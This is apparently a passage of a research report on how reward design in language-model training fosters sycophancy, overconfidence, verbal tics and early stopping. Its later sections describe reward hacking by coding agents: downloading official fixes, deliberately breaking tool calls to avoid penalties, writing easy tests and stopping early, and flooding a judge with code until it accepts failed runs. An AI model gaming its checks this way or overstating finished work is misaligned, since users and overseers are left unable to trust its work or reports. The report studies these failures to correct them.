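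Memory plausibly contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect, and Meta's later tests showed that giving a model a user profile can increase agreement without further training. OpenAI also gave differing accounts of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its first post, it described them as an established part of how it teaches its models, but in its second, it said the April update introduced an additional reward based on them. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he was surprised OpenAI had apparently not used the clicks this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. Both posts could be accurate if OpenAI had previously used the clicks more indirectly. In that case, the update increased an existing pressure for approval.

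OpenAI also believes that the changes, taken together, weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The covariance formula shows how that could happen. Let $g$ measure agreement with the user, and let the total reward combine a primary reward $r_p$ and a user-feedback reward $r_u$ with weights $w_p$ and $w_u$. At the start of training, agreement changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}E[g] = w_p\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r_p) + w_u\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r_u)$$

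Suppose that agreement has a covariance of −0.02 with the primary reward and +0.03 with user feedback, and that the two weights add up to 1. Training then makes agreement rarer if feedback has less than 40% of the weight and more common if it has more. A modest change in the weights can therefore switch training from reducing agreement to increasing it, even if the primary reward is as good as before.

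On this account, the weakened primary reward is part of the reward explanation, not an alternative to it. But reinforcement learning on the earlier mixture had apparently been restraining sycophancy, so the episode doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally makes models sycophantic. And if memory or the fresher data caused most of the weakening, the click reward contributed less. To measure its contribution, OpenAI would have to retrain the April model without the click reward, keep everything else the same, and test for sycophancy with memory on and off.

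### Choosing a release by approval

Testing a model before release can catch a fault in its reward, provided the test measures something the reward doesn't. OpenAI's A/B tests used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences between answers, and patterns of use. The clicks were also part of the reward. If people click thumbs-up too readily when a model agrees with them, training produces more agreement, and the extra clicks then count as an improvement in the A/B test. The favourable result in April would have been likely whether the model had become more useful or only more flattering.

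Choosing a release by approval is also a second round of optimisation. It works like best-of-n sampling, but selects among models or changes to a model instead of answers. Suppose each proposed change alters usefulness and flattery by independent amounts, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, and approval measures the sum. A developer who keeps only the changes that raise approval gains an average of 1.13 points of approval from each, half from usefulness and half from flattery. After five kept changes, flattery has risen by about 2.8 points on average, even though the effects of all proposed changes on flattery average zero.

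Usefulness has risen by the same amount, so users would have good reason to prefer each new version to the last, which makes the increase in flattery easy to overlook. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this increase, because it applies during training and the developer chooses what to keep afterwards. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately before combining them into an update, but it hasn't said how much user approval affects which ones it keeps.

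The A/B test in April probably did little to create the sycophancy, because one decision to launch or hold back a model applies far less selection pressure than a training run that scores many answers. The test mattered more because it gave OpenAI a reason to overrule the testers who had noticed something wrong.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promising to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good. It still used user approval elsewhere in the product. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with GPT-4o's successor, describes a router that chooses which model answers each message. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals that include how often users prefer a response, when they switch models, and measured correctness.

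### Measuring sycophancy in later models

Developers now publish more figures, but the figures measure different things. The GPT-5 card gives a score for sycophancy. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3 Instant, a later ChatGPT model, instead reports on "emotional reliance" in simulated conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) estimates how often sycophancy occurred in real conversations.

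| Measurement | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, fixed conversations | Average sycophancy score, lower is better | GPT-4o 0.145; GPT-5 main model 0.052; GPT-5 thinking model 0.040 |
| GPT-5 main model, real traffic | How common sycophancy was in a random sample of responses | 69% lower than GPT-4o for free users, 75% lower for paid users |
| GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 Instant, simulated users | Share of messages that comply with policy on emotional reliance | 0.945, 0.952 and 0.992 |
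| Claude, March and April 2026 | Share of personal-guidance conversations with sycophantic behaviour | 9% |

For GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training, so the fall from 0.145 to 0.052 is in something the company had directly optimised. The drop in real traffic was at least as large, which suggests the improvement carried over into ordinary use. But if similar graders judged both, they could have missed the same subtle forms of agreement. The card reports that people agreed with its hallucination grader 75% of the time but gives no such check for the sycophancy score. GPT-5 also differs from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward.

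Emotional reliance is a narrower concern. OpenAI's policy is that a model should not encourage exclusive relationships or dependence on itself. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on a revision of GPT-5 meant to respond better to users in distress. Its later system cards report tests with simulated users designed to provoke failures, so the results don't estimate how often failures happen in ordinary use. OpenAI found GPT-5.5 Instant largely comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant, with a decline on emotional reliance that was not statistically significant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an improvement over the preceding GPT-5.6 Sol. A model could do well on this measure and still praise a weak business plan, because such praise need not encourage dependence.

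Anthropic's study gives a better idea of how common sycophancy is in use. The company sampled a million conversations, kept one set per user, and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the assistant was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones.

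Claude was also sycophantic more often when users pushed back, in 18% of those conversations compared with 9% of the others. Anthropic attributes this to Claude being trained to be helpful and empathetic while hearing only one side of a dispute. These figures aren't enough to confirm that explanation, because people may push back more often in conversations that are already difficult.

Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial relationship problems for training. The model produced two responses to each problem, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's published principles. The resulting model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it also improved on other topics. For the comparison, Anthropic had the new model continue real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, as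 if the previous replies were its own, which makes it harder for a model to change course. But choosing conversations where older models had failed also favours a newer model with different weaknesses. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

Other reports from Anthropic describe the same trend. *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an online check of developers' claims, records that Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1 in tests using Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 reports a marked improvement over Sonnet 4.6, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. A measure that counts only excessive agreement would miss a model that had become needlessly discouraging. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, rates its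 performance on user wellbeing as broadly comparable to that of Opus 5, but user wellbeing is again a wider category than sycophancy.

Judging by these results, sycophancy has probably fallen since GPT-4o, at least in the forms developers test for. The results can't be used to rank companies, because a score of 0.052 and a rate of 9% aren't on the same scale. Nearly all of them also come from the companies that trained the models. Meta's tests with synthetic user profiles provide a somewhat independent comparison, though Meta builds competing models.

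### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, many users objected. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that users posting under the hashtag #keep4o described the old model as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and its successors as "cold" and "robotic". OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, then retired it on 13 February 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users were protesting again, partly over the newer model's colder personality.

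The April update lasted only a few days, and these users missed the version of GPT-4o that remained after it. By OpenAI's own score, that version was still nearly three times as sycophantic as the model that replaced it, but this does not establish that its admirers simply wanted to hear that they were right.

Their posts suggest a wider range of reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of personal attachment, such as companionship, in 402 (27%). Some users had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around it, and objected to losing it without notice. Others found GPT-5 less creative or less competent. In 93 posts, users expressed both practical dependence on the model and personal attachment to it.

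Some of the anger was about OpenAI's conduct. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger set of posts by theme, placing 8,548 (about 15%) under experiences with GPT-4o and 8,787 under the company's response and users' trust in it. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected comments in Japanese and English soon after the switch. One Japanese user called the old model "a friend of my heart", and an English-speaking user complained that the new one contradicted itself.

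People who post under a campaign's hashtag are likely to be more attached to the model than most users, and none of these counts measures how often GPT-4o had flattered them. When OpenAI announced the model's retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That would be about half a million people if OpenAI still had the 500 million weekly users it had in April 2025. The percentage may understate demand, since OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users.

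The protests show that people approve of a model for many different reasons. A thumbs-up may reflect useful work, a familiar manner, warmth or agreement, and a reward based on clicks is the same for all of them. OpenAI then used feedback from users who liked GPT-4o to shape the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and gave users controls for warmth and enthusiasm. These changes could restore what people valued without the flattery, but only if the company measures the two separately.

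Users can also approve of conversations that harm them. An Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, described in The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, found rare cases where the conversation undermined the user's ability to make decisions. The affected users initially rated those conversations positively.

After the April episode, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help users who enjoy flattery at first but later tire of it or regret acting on it. It would do much less for people who have come to depend on a model, because they may stay satisfied as long as they can use it.

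## Why do trained models sound more certain than they are?

People who can't check an answer often judge it by how sure it sounds, so a reward based on their judgments may favour certainty as well as agreement. Researchers test for overconfidence by comparing a model's confidence with how often it is right. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level.

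The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, measure the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps according to how many answers each bin holds:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(b) - \text{acc}(b)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 95% confident in each of 60 answers and gets 48 of them (80%) right. It is 60% confident in each of the other 40 and gets 22 (55%) right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

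An underconfident model can have the same error as an overconfident one, because the formula uses only the size of each gap, not its direction. Confidence can also be uninformative even when the error is zero. If a model reports 70% confidence in every answer and gets 70% right, its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong ones. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

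### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The best-known early evidence is in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023). It tested the model on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The model's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 0.7 percentage points before post-training and 7.4 after.

The low starting figure comes from pretraining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a model gave too much probability to the texts it rated as likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the pretraining loss. Training therefore tends to remove the excess.

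Reinforcement learning does not tend to keep a model calibrated. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and that a calibrated model gives them those probabilities. If the grader awards one point for a right answer, A earns 0.7 on average and B earns 0.3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reweighting formula multiplies the odds of A by $e^4$, or about 55, which raises its probability to more than 99% even though A is still right only 70% of the time.

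Under this grader, the model scores best by always choosing the likelier answer, so its probabilities stop showing how likely each answer is to be correct. This happens even though the grader doesn't reward confident wording, so the rise in GPT-4's calibration error is weak evidence that the reward favoured a confident manner. The error was also measured from the probabilities GPT-4 gave to four answer letters, and users don't normally see those probabilities.

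A model may lose some of this kind of calibration as it improves. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated pretrained model must make up some of the facts it can't learn, so training a model to stop making things up also makes it less calibrated.

### How well calibrated are recent models?

Recent tests of models' stated confidence give mixed results. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 98% stated confidence but was right only about 82% of the time. Almost all its answers fell in the top confidence bin. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the "clean" condition and mildly overconfident in the "buried" one.

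*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more overconfident on harder questions because they didn't lower their stated confidence enough. Stated confidence had an average correlation with the actual chance of being right of 0.94 among five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and 0.48 among the other models. Reasoning models usually go through more reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, so this result is evidence against the simple view that more such training makes confidence less informative. But a high correlation doesn't rule out overconfidence, since a model can be more confident in the answers that are more likely to be right and still be too confident in all of them.

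Working through a problem can also make a model's confidence less accurate. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models how confident they were before and after solving each problem. On logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error rose from 0.341 to 0.472 after it wrote out its reasoning, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. Both models compared, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had lower calibration error on trivia than on logic.

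*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls the average errors for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.12 to 0.13) respectable. In the worst bin, however, the error was 0.22 for Opus 4.5, 0.5 for GPT-5.2 and 0.75 for Gemini 3.1.

Strong models can also be underconfident. On questions that *ConfidenceBench* (2026) classed as unknowable, they tended to state 25% confidence, the level meant for "I don't know", although they guessed correctly far more than 25% of the time.

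Overconfidence is therefore common in current models but depends heavily on the model and the task. These tests examined finished models, so finding out how much of the overconfidence came from training requires experiments that change the reward.

### Do reward models prefer confident answers?

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, first tested whether reward models favor answers that express high confidence. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a public collection that marks one answer in each pair as better, and added a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether the answer was the better or the worse of its original pair. When the better answer had a low score and the worse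 answer a high one, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than they had without scores.

A reward model's preference between answers that differ only in their stated confidence can't come from the quality of the answers. The model may have learned it from people, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) suggests, citing earlier work in which annotators often preferred confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Preference data also rarely contain numerical confidence scores, so the model could be extrapolating wrongly from ordinary writing, where a low score usually does accompany a weaker answer.

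Leng and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B in several ways. The first version used ordinary reinforcement learning, and no prompt asked for a confidence score. In the second, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for one. The third used the same prompts with a corrected reward model, which the researchers had trained further to prefer high confidence on answers people had chosen and low confidence on answers they had rejected. The table gives the calibration error when the model answered without reasoning first.

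| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Prompts ask for confidence | Same prompts, corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 |
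| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 |

The paper reports that ordinary training made calibration worse, but on Llama the calibration error fell in four of the six tests. On a second model, Mistral 7B, it rose in most of them, though by less than two percentage points each time. Ordinary training never scored a stated confidence, so the reward model's bias had little chance to take effect. Training also made Llama more accurate on most of these tests, which narrows the gap between its accuracy and the high confidence it already claimed.

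The last two columns are a better test because only the reward model differs between them. Correcting the reward model reduced the error on all six tests. Training with the uncorrected one also made stated confidence almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. On SciQ, AUROC fell from 0.61 before training to 0.50 with the uncorrected reward model, but was still 0.61 with the corrected one. For small models that give their confidence as a number, this is good evidence that a grader's preference for confidence carries over to the trained model.

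The researchers also tried leaving the reward model alone and adjusting its scores. This method removes the stated confidence from an answer, obtains a score $\hat r$ for what remains, and compares it with $\bar r$, a running average of recent scores. If $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward becomes

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

An answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 points if the model's stated confidence is 90% and loses 0.8 if it is 10%. For an answer one point below average, the gain and loss are swapped. This method gave a lower error than the corrected reward model on five of the six tests. Both corrections kept most of the benefit of ordinary training on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Llama scored 7.34 before reinforcement learning, 8.00 after ordinary training, and 8.05 and 7.87 with the two corrections.

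Neither method requires known correct answers, so both are easy to use. But both tie confidence to graders' preferences rather than to the truth. If graders favour a persuasive wrong answer, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators often did, the model will learn to state it with high confidence.

### Length and formatting

Reward models can favour other features of style in much the same way, and length is the best-studied case. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) examined reinforcement learning in three settings and found that longer answers accounted for much of the rise in reward. A reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement over the supervised model. This second result suggests that both the reward and the evaluations gave credit for length, which casts doubt on both.

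Public rankings have the same problem. Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to users' votes. In 2024, its operators added a version that estimates the effect of style at the same time:

$$\log\frac{P(a \text{ beats } b)}{P(b \text{ beats } a)} = s_a - s_b + \gamma \cdot (z_a - z_b)$$

Here $s$ is a model's strength, $z$ measures an answer's length and its use of headings, bold type and lists, and $\gamma$ is the weight voters appear to give each of these features. Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

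An adjustment like this can remove too much. If longer answers also tend to contain more useful information, the regression may attribute some of that value to length. Leng and colleagues' test of reward models avoids this problem because it compares answers that differ only in their confidence score.

### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

A model can also learn to overstate what it knows when style doesn't affect its grade. In one of Kalai and colleagues' examples, a user asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

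"Why Language Models Hallucinate" begins its explanation with pretraining. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn, and many appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give no credit for it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark each answer right or wrong and give nothing for abstaining. The tenth gives partial credit, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

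Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of answering correctly. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess earns $p$ on average and abstaining earns 0, so even a very poor guess is worth making. If a wrong answer instead costs $k$ points, a guess earns

$$p - (1-p)k$$

This is positive only when $p$ exceeds $k/(1+k)$. To make a model abstain whenever its chance of being right is below some threshold $t$, the grader should set the penalty at $t/(1-t)$. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3, and 90% requires 9. Giving $t$ points for abstaining, with no penalty for errors, creates the same incentive. In the earlier example of false claims about finished work, credit for an honest report of failure worked the same way.

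The argument explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but not why the answer sounds so sure. A grader that checks only the fact gives "Paris" and "probably Paris" the same mark, so a model could guess while stating only 20% confidence. The 98% confidence that GPT-5.6 Sol reported needs a further explanation, such as a reward model that scores confident wording higher or poor calibration in the model itself.

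Kalai and colleagues argue that although benchmarks don't train models, developers in effect optimise benchmark scores by using them to choose data, methods and models. Choosing releases by user approval has a similar effect. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards affects models more directly, because it trains them on scores from a checking program that usually gives zero to both a wrong answer and an "I don't know".

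Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example of how accuracy can mislead a developer. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini gets more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

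They then tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table compares scores with and without this check, first by ordinary accuracy and then with instructions that gave the model the equivalent of a one-point penalty for errors.

| Model | Accuracy, without → with check | Score with stated penalty, without → with check |
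|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced errors in all four models, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for every one. When the penalty was stated, the check improved every score.

The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties equivalent to 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers they attempted were right. The instructions gave them no reason to guess that often, so the models must have been following a habit from training or overestimating their chances of being right.

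A more direct test is to change the reward during training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave full credit for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and none for a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B, which had rarely abstained before this training, then abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and 27.5% in GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Of the PopQA questions it did answer, it got 40.2% right, up from 22.3% before the training. On GPQA the share was 60.9%, up from 49.4%. The model mostly abstained where it would otherwise have been wrong, although it also lost some correct answers.

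This reward has the opposite flaw if training goes far enough. "I don't know" always earns full marks, so a policy that never answered would get a perfect score on short questions. The trained model did not come close to that. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the credit for abstaining and found that it directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. A moderate credit could reduce errors considerably with little loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

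Both training experiments changed how often models abstained by changing only the reward. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest claim in *Epistemic Traps*, that safe behaviour depends on a model's prior beliefs and not on a gradual increase in reward. Xu and colleagues apply this claim to hallucination as well as sycophancy. Mistaken beliefs could still explain why a model guesses too often when it has been told the penalty.

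Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that changing the benchmarks would have limits. Users rarely say how certain they want a model to be before it answers, and a wrong figure for a lift's capacity matters more than an invented meaning for an acronym. Scoring every response as right, wrong or abstaining also leaves out useful hedged answers, such as those that begin "I would guess". A model could learn to abstain at the right times and still phrase its other answers too confidently.

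### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

Researchers can rarely trace a stylistic habit in a deployed model to the reward that caused it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an exception. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the company found that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often, usually in metaphors. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but it became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

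The first clue was that mentions of goblins were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. The "Nerdy" personality, which came with instructions to be playful, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. If the model had picked up the habit from the internet, the mentions would probably have been spread more evenly.

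The instructions only partly explained the concentration of creature words, so OpenAI compared responses that used the words with responses to the same training tasks that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality was meant to encourage playfulness, but it favoured one particular sign of it, scoring responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The words also became more common as training went on.

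The habit then spread to responses that this reward had never scored. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. Later training probably reinforced the habit, because developers use one model's responses as supervised fine-tuning examples for another. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

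OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them in Codex, its coding agent.

This is strong evidence for the first three of the four steps, because OpenAI examined which words the reward favored, tracked them through training and found them in ordinary use. It is weaker evidence of how much each cause contributed, because OpenAI changed the reward and the data together and reported no training run that changed only one of them.

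The case also shows how a habit can begin with a reward and then spread through imitation. The sycophancy that Yang and colleagues found after supervised fine-tuning may have developed the same way. Overconfidence could also pass from model to model like this, but it would be much harder to trace. OpenAI could search its data for "goblin", whereas finding an unjustified claim of certainty requires checking whether the answer is right.

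## Which training signals reward stopping early and claiming success?

A false claim of success is easier to catch in programming than in most other work, because a developer can run the code and read a log of every command the model ran. Developers have also described the rewards for some coding agents in detail. We can therefore follow a training run from task to score and look for places where unfinished work could earn a reward.

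### From the task to the tool calls

A training task for a coding agent usually consists of a codebase with a bug and a description of what should change. The agent works in an isolated copy of the codebase. At each turn it makes a tool call, such as reading a file or running a command, and sees the result. When it decides it has finished, it submits its changes and a program runs tests on them. The agent attempts each task several times, and training increases the likelihood of the higher-scoring attempts.

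Developers need many such tasks, and the Qwen team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), about an open coding model, describes two ways of making them. The team takes real repairs from the code-sharing site GitHub and restores each codebase to its state before the repair. It also inserts faults into working code, which produced about 800,000 tasks. For the GitHub tasks, another agent sets up the codebase and writes the script that checks the repair, but the team found that this agent sometimes took superficial shortcuts. A script that accepts the faulty code would give the full reward for doing nothing, so the team filters out scripts that don't work.

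Another weakness is that the isolated copy may contain the answer. In early training runs for *Maco-RL* (2026), models retrieved the official repair from the project's history or copied the missing code from a duplicate elsewhere on the system. The developers then removed these sources. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), another paper from the Qwen team, points out that tests check only the final state of the codebase and not how the agent reached it, so they couldn't have caught the copying. A user may not mind a copied repair that works, but copying can't fix a fault that nobody has repaired yet.

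Rules about which attempts count in training can also reward avoiding work. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model partly on how users respond to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company used to discard any example containing an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1. An agent with a 30% chance of success averages −0.4 by trying and 0 by breaking the call. A discarded example has no direct effect on training, but each penalty for an ordinary failure makes that response less likely and all others, including a broken call, more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

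Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor changed the reward. This is direct evidence from a developer that a reward taught a model to do less. Jackson and colleagues write as if Composer understood the rule it was exploiting, but the behaviour alone doesn't establish that.

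### Limits on length and time

Every training run has limits on the number of turns and the amount of text. In *SWE-Master* (2026), which describes the training of an open coding agent, a run initially earned no reward if it reached a limit before the agent submitted anything. Early in training, this happened in about 20% of runs, and 24.3% of those runs already contained a working fix.

*SWE-Master* scores each attempt by subtracting the average reward of the other attempts from its own. Suppose an agent makes four attempts. It submits a working repair in the first and a faulty one in the second. It runs out of turns in the other two, with a working repair in the third and a faulty one in the fourth. Only the first attempt earns a reward, which is 1, so it scores 1 and the other three score −1/3 each. Training therefore discourages the unsubmitted working repair as strongly as the faulty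 ones. The researchers later made the system submit whatever the agent had when time ran out, with half the usual reward if the repair worked. The third attempt then scores about +0.17, so training makes it more likely.

The original rule also gave the agent a reason to skip its final checks. Suppose its repair has a 60% chance of being right, and further checking would raise that to 75% but carry a 25% risk of running out of turns. Submitting now earns 0.60 on average. Checking first earns 0.56 if running out of turns means no reward, and 0.66 if a working repair still earns half the reward when turns run out.

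That incentive follows from the rule, but early in training the researchers saw nearly the opposite. The agent kept writing and rewriting tests without submitting, the average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed. With the new rule, both the reward and the number of turns rose. The Qwen team also penalises runs that exceed the maximum number of turns, yet its agent's average run grew from 50 turns to 130 during training. A limit on length therefore doesn't necessarily teach an agent to stop early, because training can lengthen runs if longer ones pass more tests.

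Some developers penalise length before a run reaches the limit. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a penalty that grows steadily once a run passes a set number of steps. Because a long failure then scores lower than a short one, an agent that recognises a hopeless task does better to give up quickly, as in the earlier example of false claims. *FrogNano* (2026) removes that incentive by penalising only successful runs. If a successful run uses $n$ tokens and the first $N$ are free, then beyond that point it earns

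$$R = 1 - \alpha \ln(n/N)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a run twice as long as the free allowance loses about 0.07. Every failure earns zero, however long it was, so giving up early gains nothing. But the formula still favours the shorter of two repairs that pass the tests, even if the longer one includes work that the user asked for and the tests don't cover.

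The training algorithm can introduce an unintended length bias. A common version of the algorithm divides each run's effect by the run's length, which favours short correct answers and long wrong ones. *SWE-Master* divides by a constant instead.

Agents may also train under tighter limits than they later work under. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) limited training runs to 60 turns and about 65,000 tokens to save money, but allowed 150 turns and about 131,000 tokens in evaluation. An agent that learns to finish within 60 turns might still stop early when it has more. This is an inference from the set-up, which researchers could test by training the same agent under two limits and comparing how much work the two versions do under the longer one.

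### The tests, the judge and the final message

Once the agent submits, its reward depends on what the tests cover, and the tests in the async case missed the unfinished work. Fu describes a related pattern, seen while training and evaluating large agents, in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*. An agent would reason about which tests the evaluation was likely to run, write a couple of easy ones itself, and stop as soon as they passed, leaving the real requirement unmet.

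Fu doesn't call this reward hacking, because the agent exploits no loophole. Under this report's broader definition, it is reward hacking if the unfinished work scores well. The link to training is less certain than in Cursor's case. Fu infers from the agents' reasoning that they were catering to an imagined grader, but says the underlying cause is still unclear.

The agent usually ends with a message about what it has done. A test suite doesn't check this message, so for the same work, the agent gets the same reward whether it admits that half is unfinished or claims to be done. Tests therefore don't discourage overselling, though they don't directly encourage it either. A false summary can earn extra reward only if a person or an automated judge reads it.

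The Qwen team used such a judge to choose examples for supervised fine-tuning. The judge compared answers on a checklist that included accuracy, usefulness and conversational style. A persuasive summary could score well on it. But the report doesn't describe this happening, and the team also used an agent to run the proposed code and reject answers that didn't work.

Automated judges can reward the appearance of success during training. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent trained on tasks such as searching, with a language-model judge providing part of the reward. The agent learned to fill its output with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge until it accepted failed runs. Adding a check on the style of the output stopped this.

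### What happened when Qwen blocked a shortcut

The Qwen team's training curves compare runs with and without a shortcut. The team had already removed each codebase's links to GitHub and its records of later changes, but as reinforcement learning continued, the agent found other ways to download the official fix. Cutting off internet access would have prevented legitimate work such as installing software, so the team added a filter that blocked any command combining a link to the project with a tool for downloading from it. The filter also told the agent that such commands were prohibited.

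The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* plots scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, against training steps, with and without the filter. Without the filter, the agent learned to retrieve the official answers as it became more capable. The team inspected the agent's attempts from the filtered run by hand and reported that this behaviour had effectively disappeared. The growth from 50 turns to 130 happened in the filtered run, so the agent did more work when it couldn't look up the answer.

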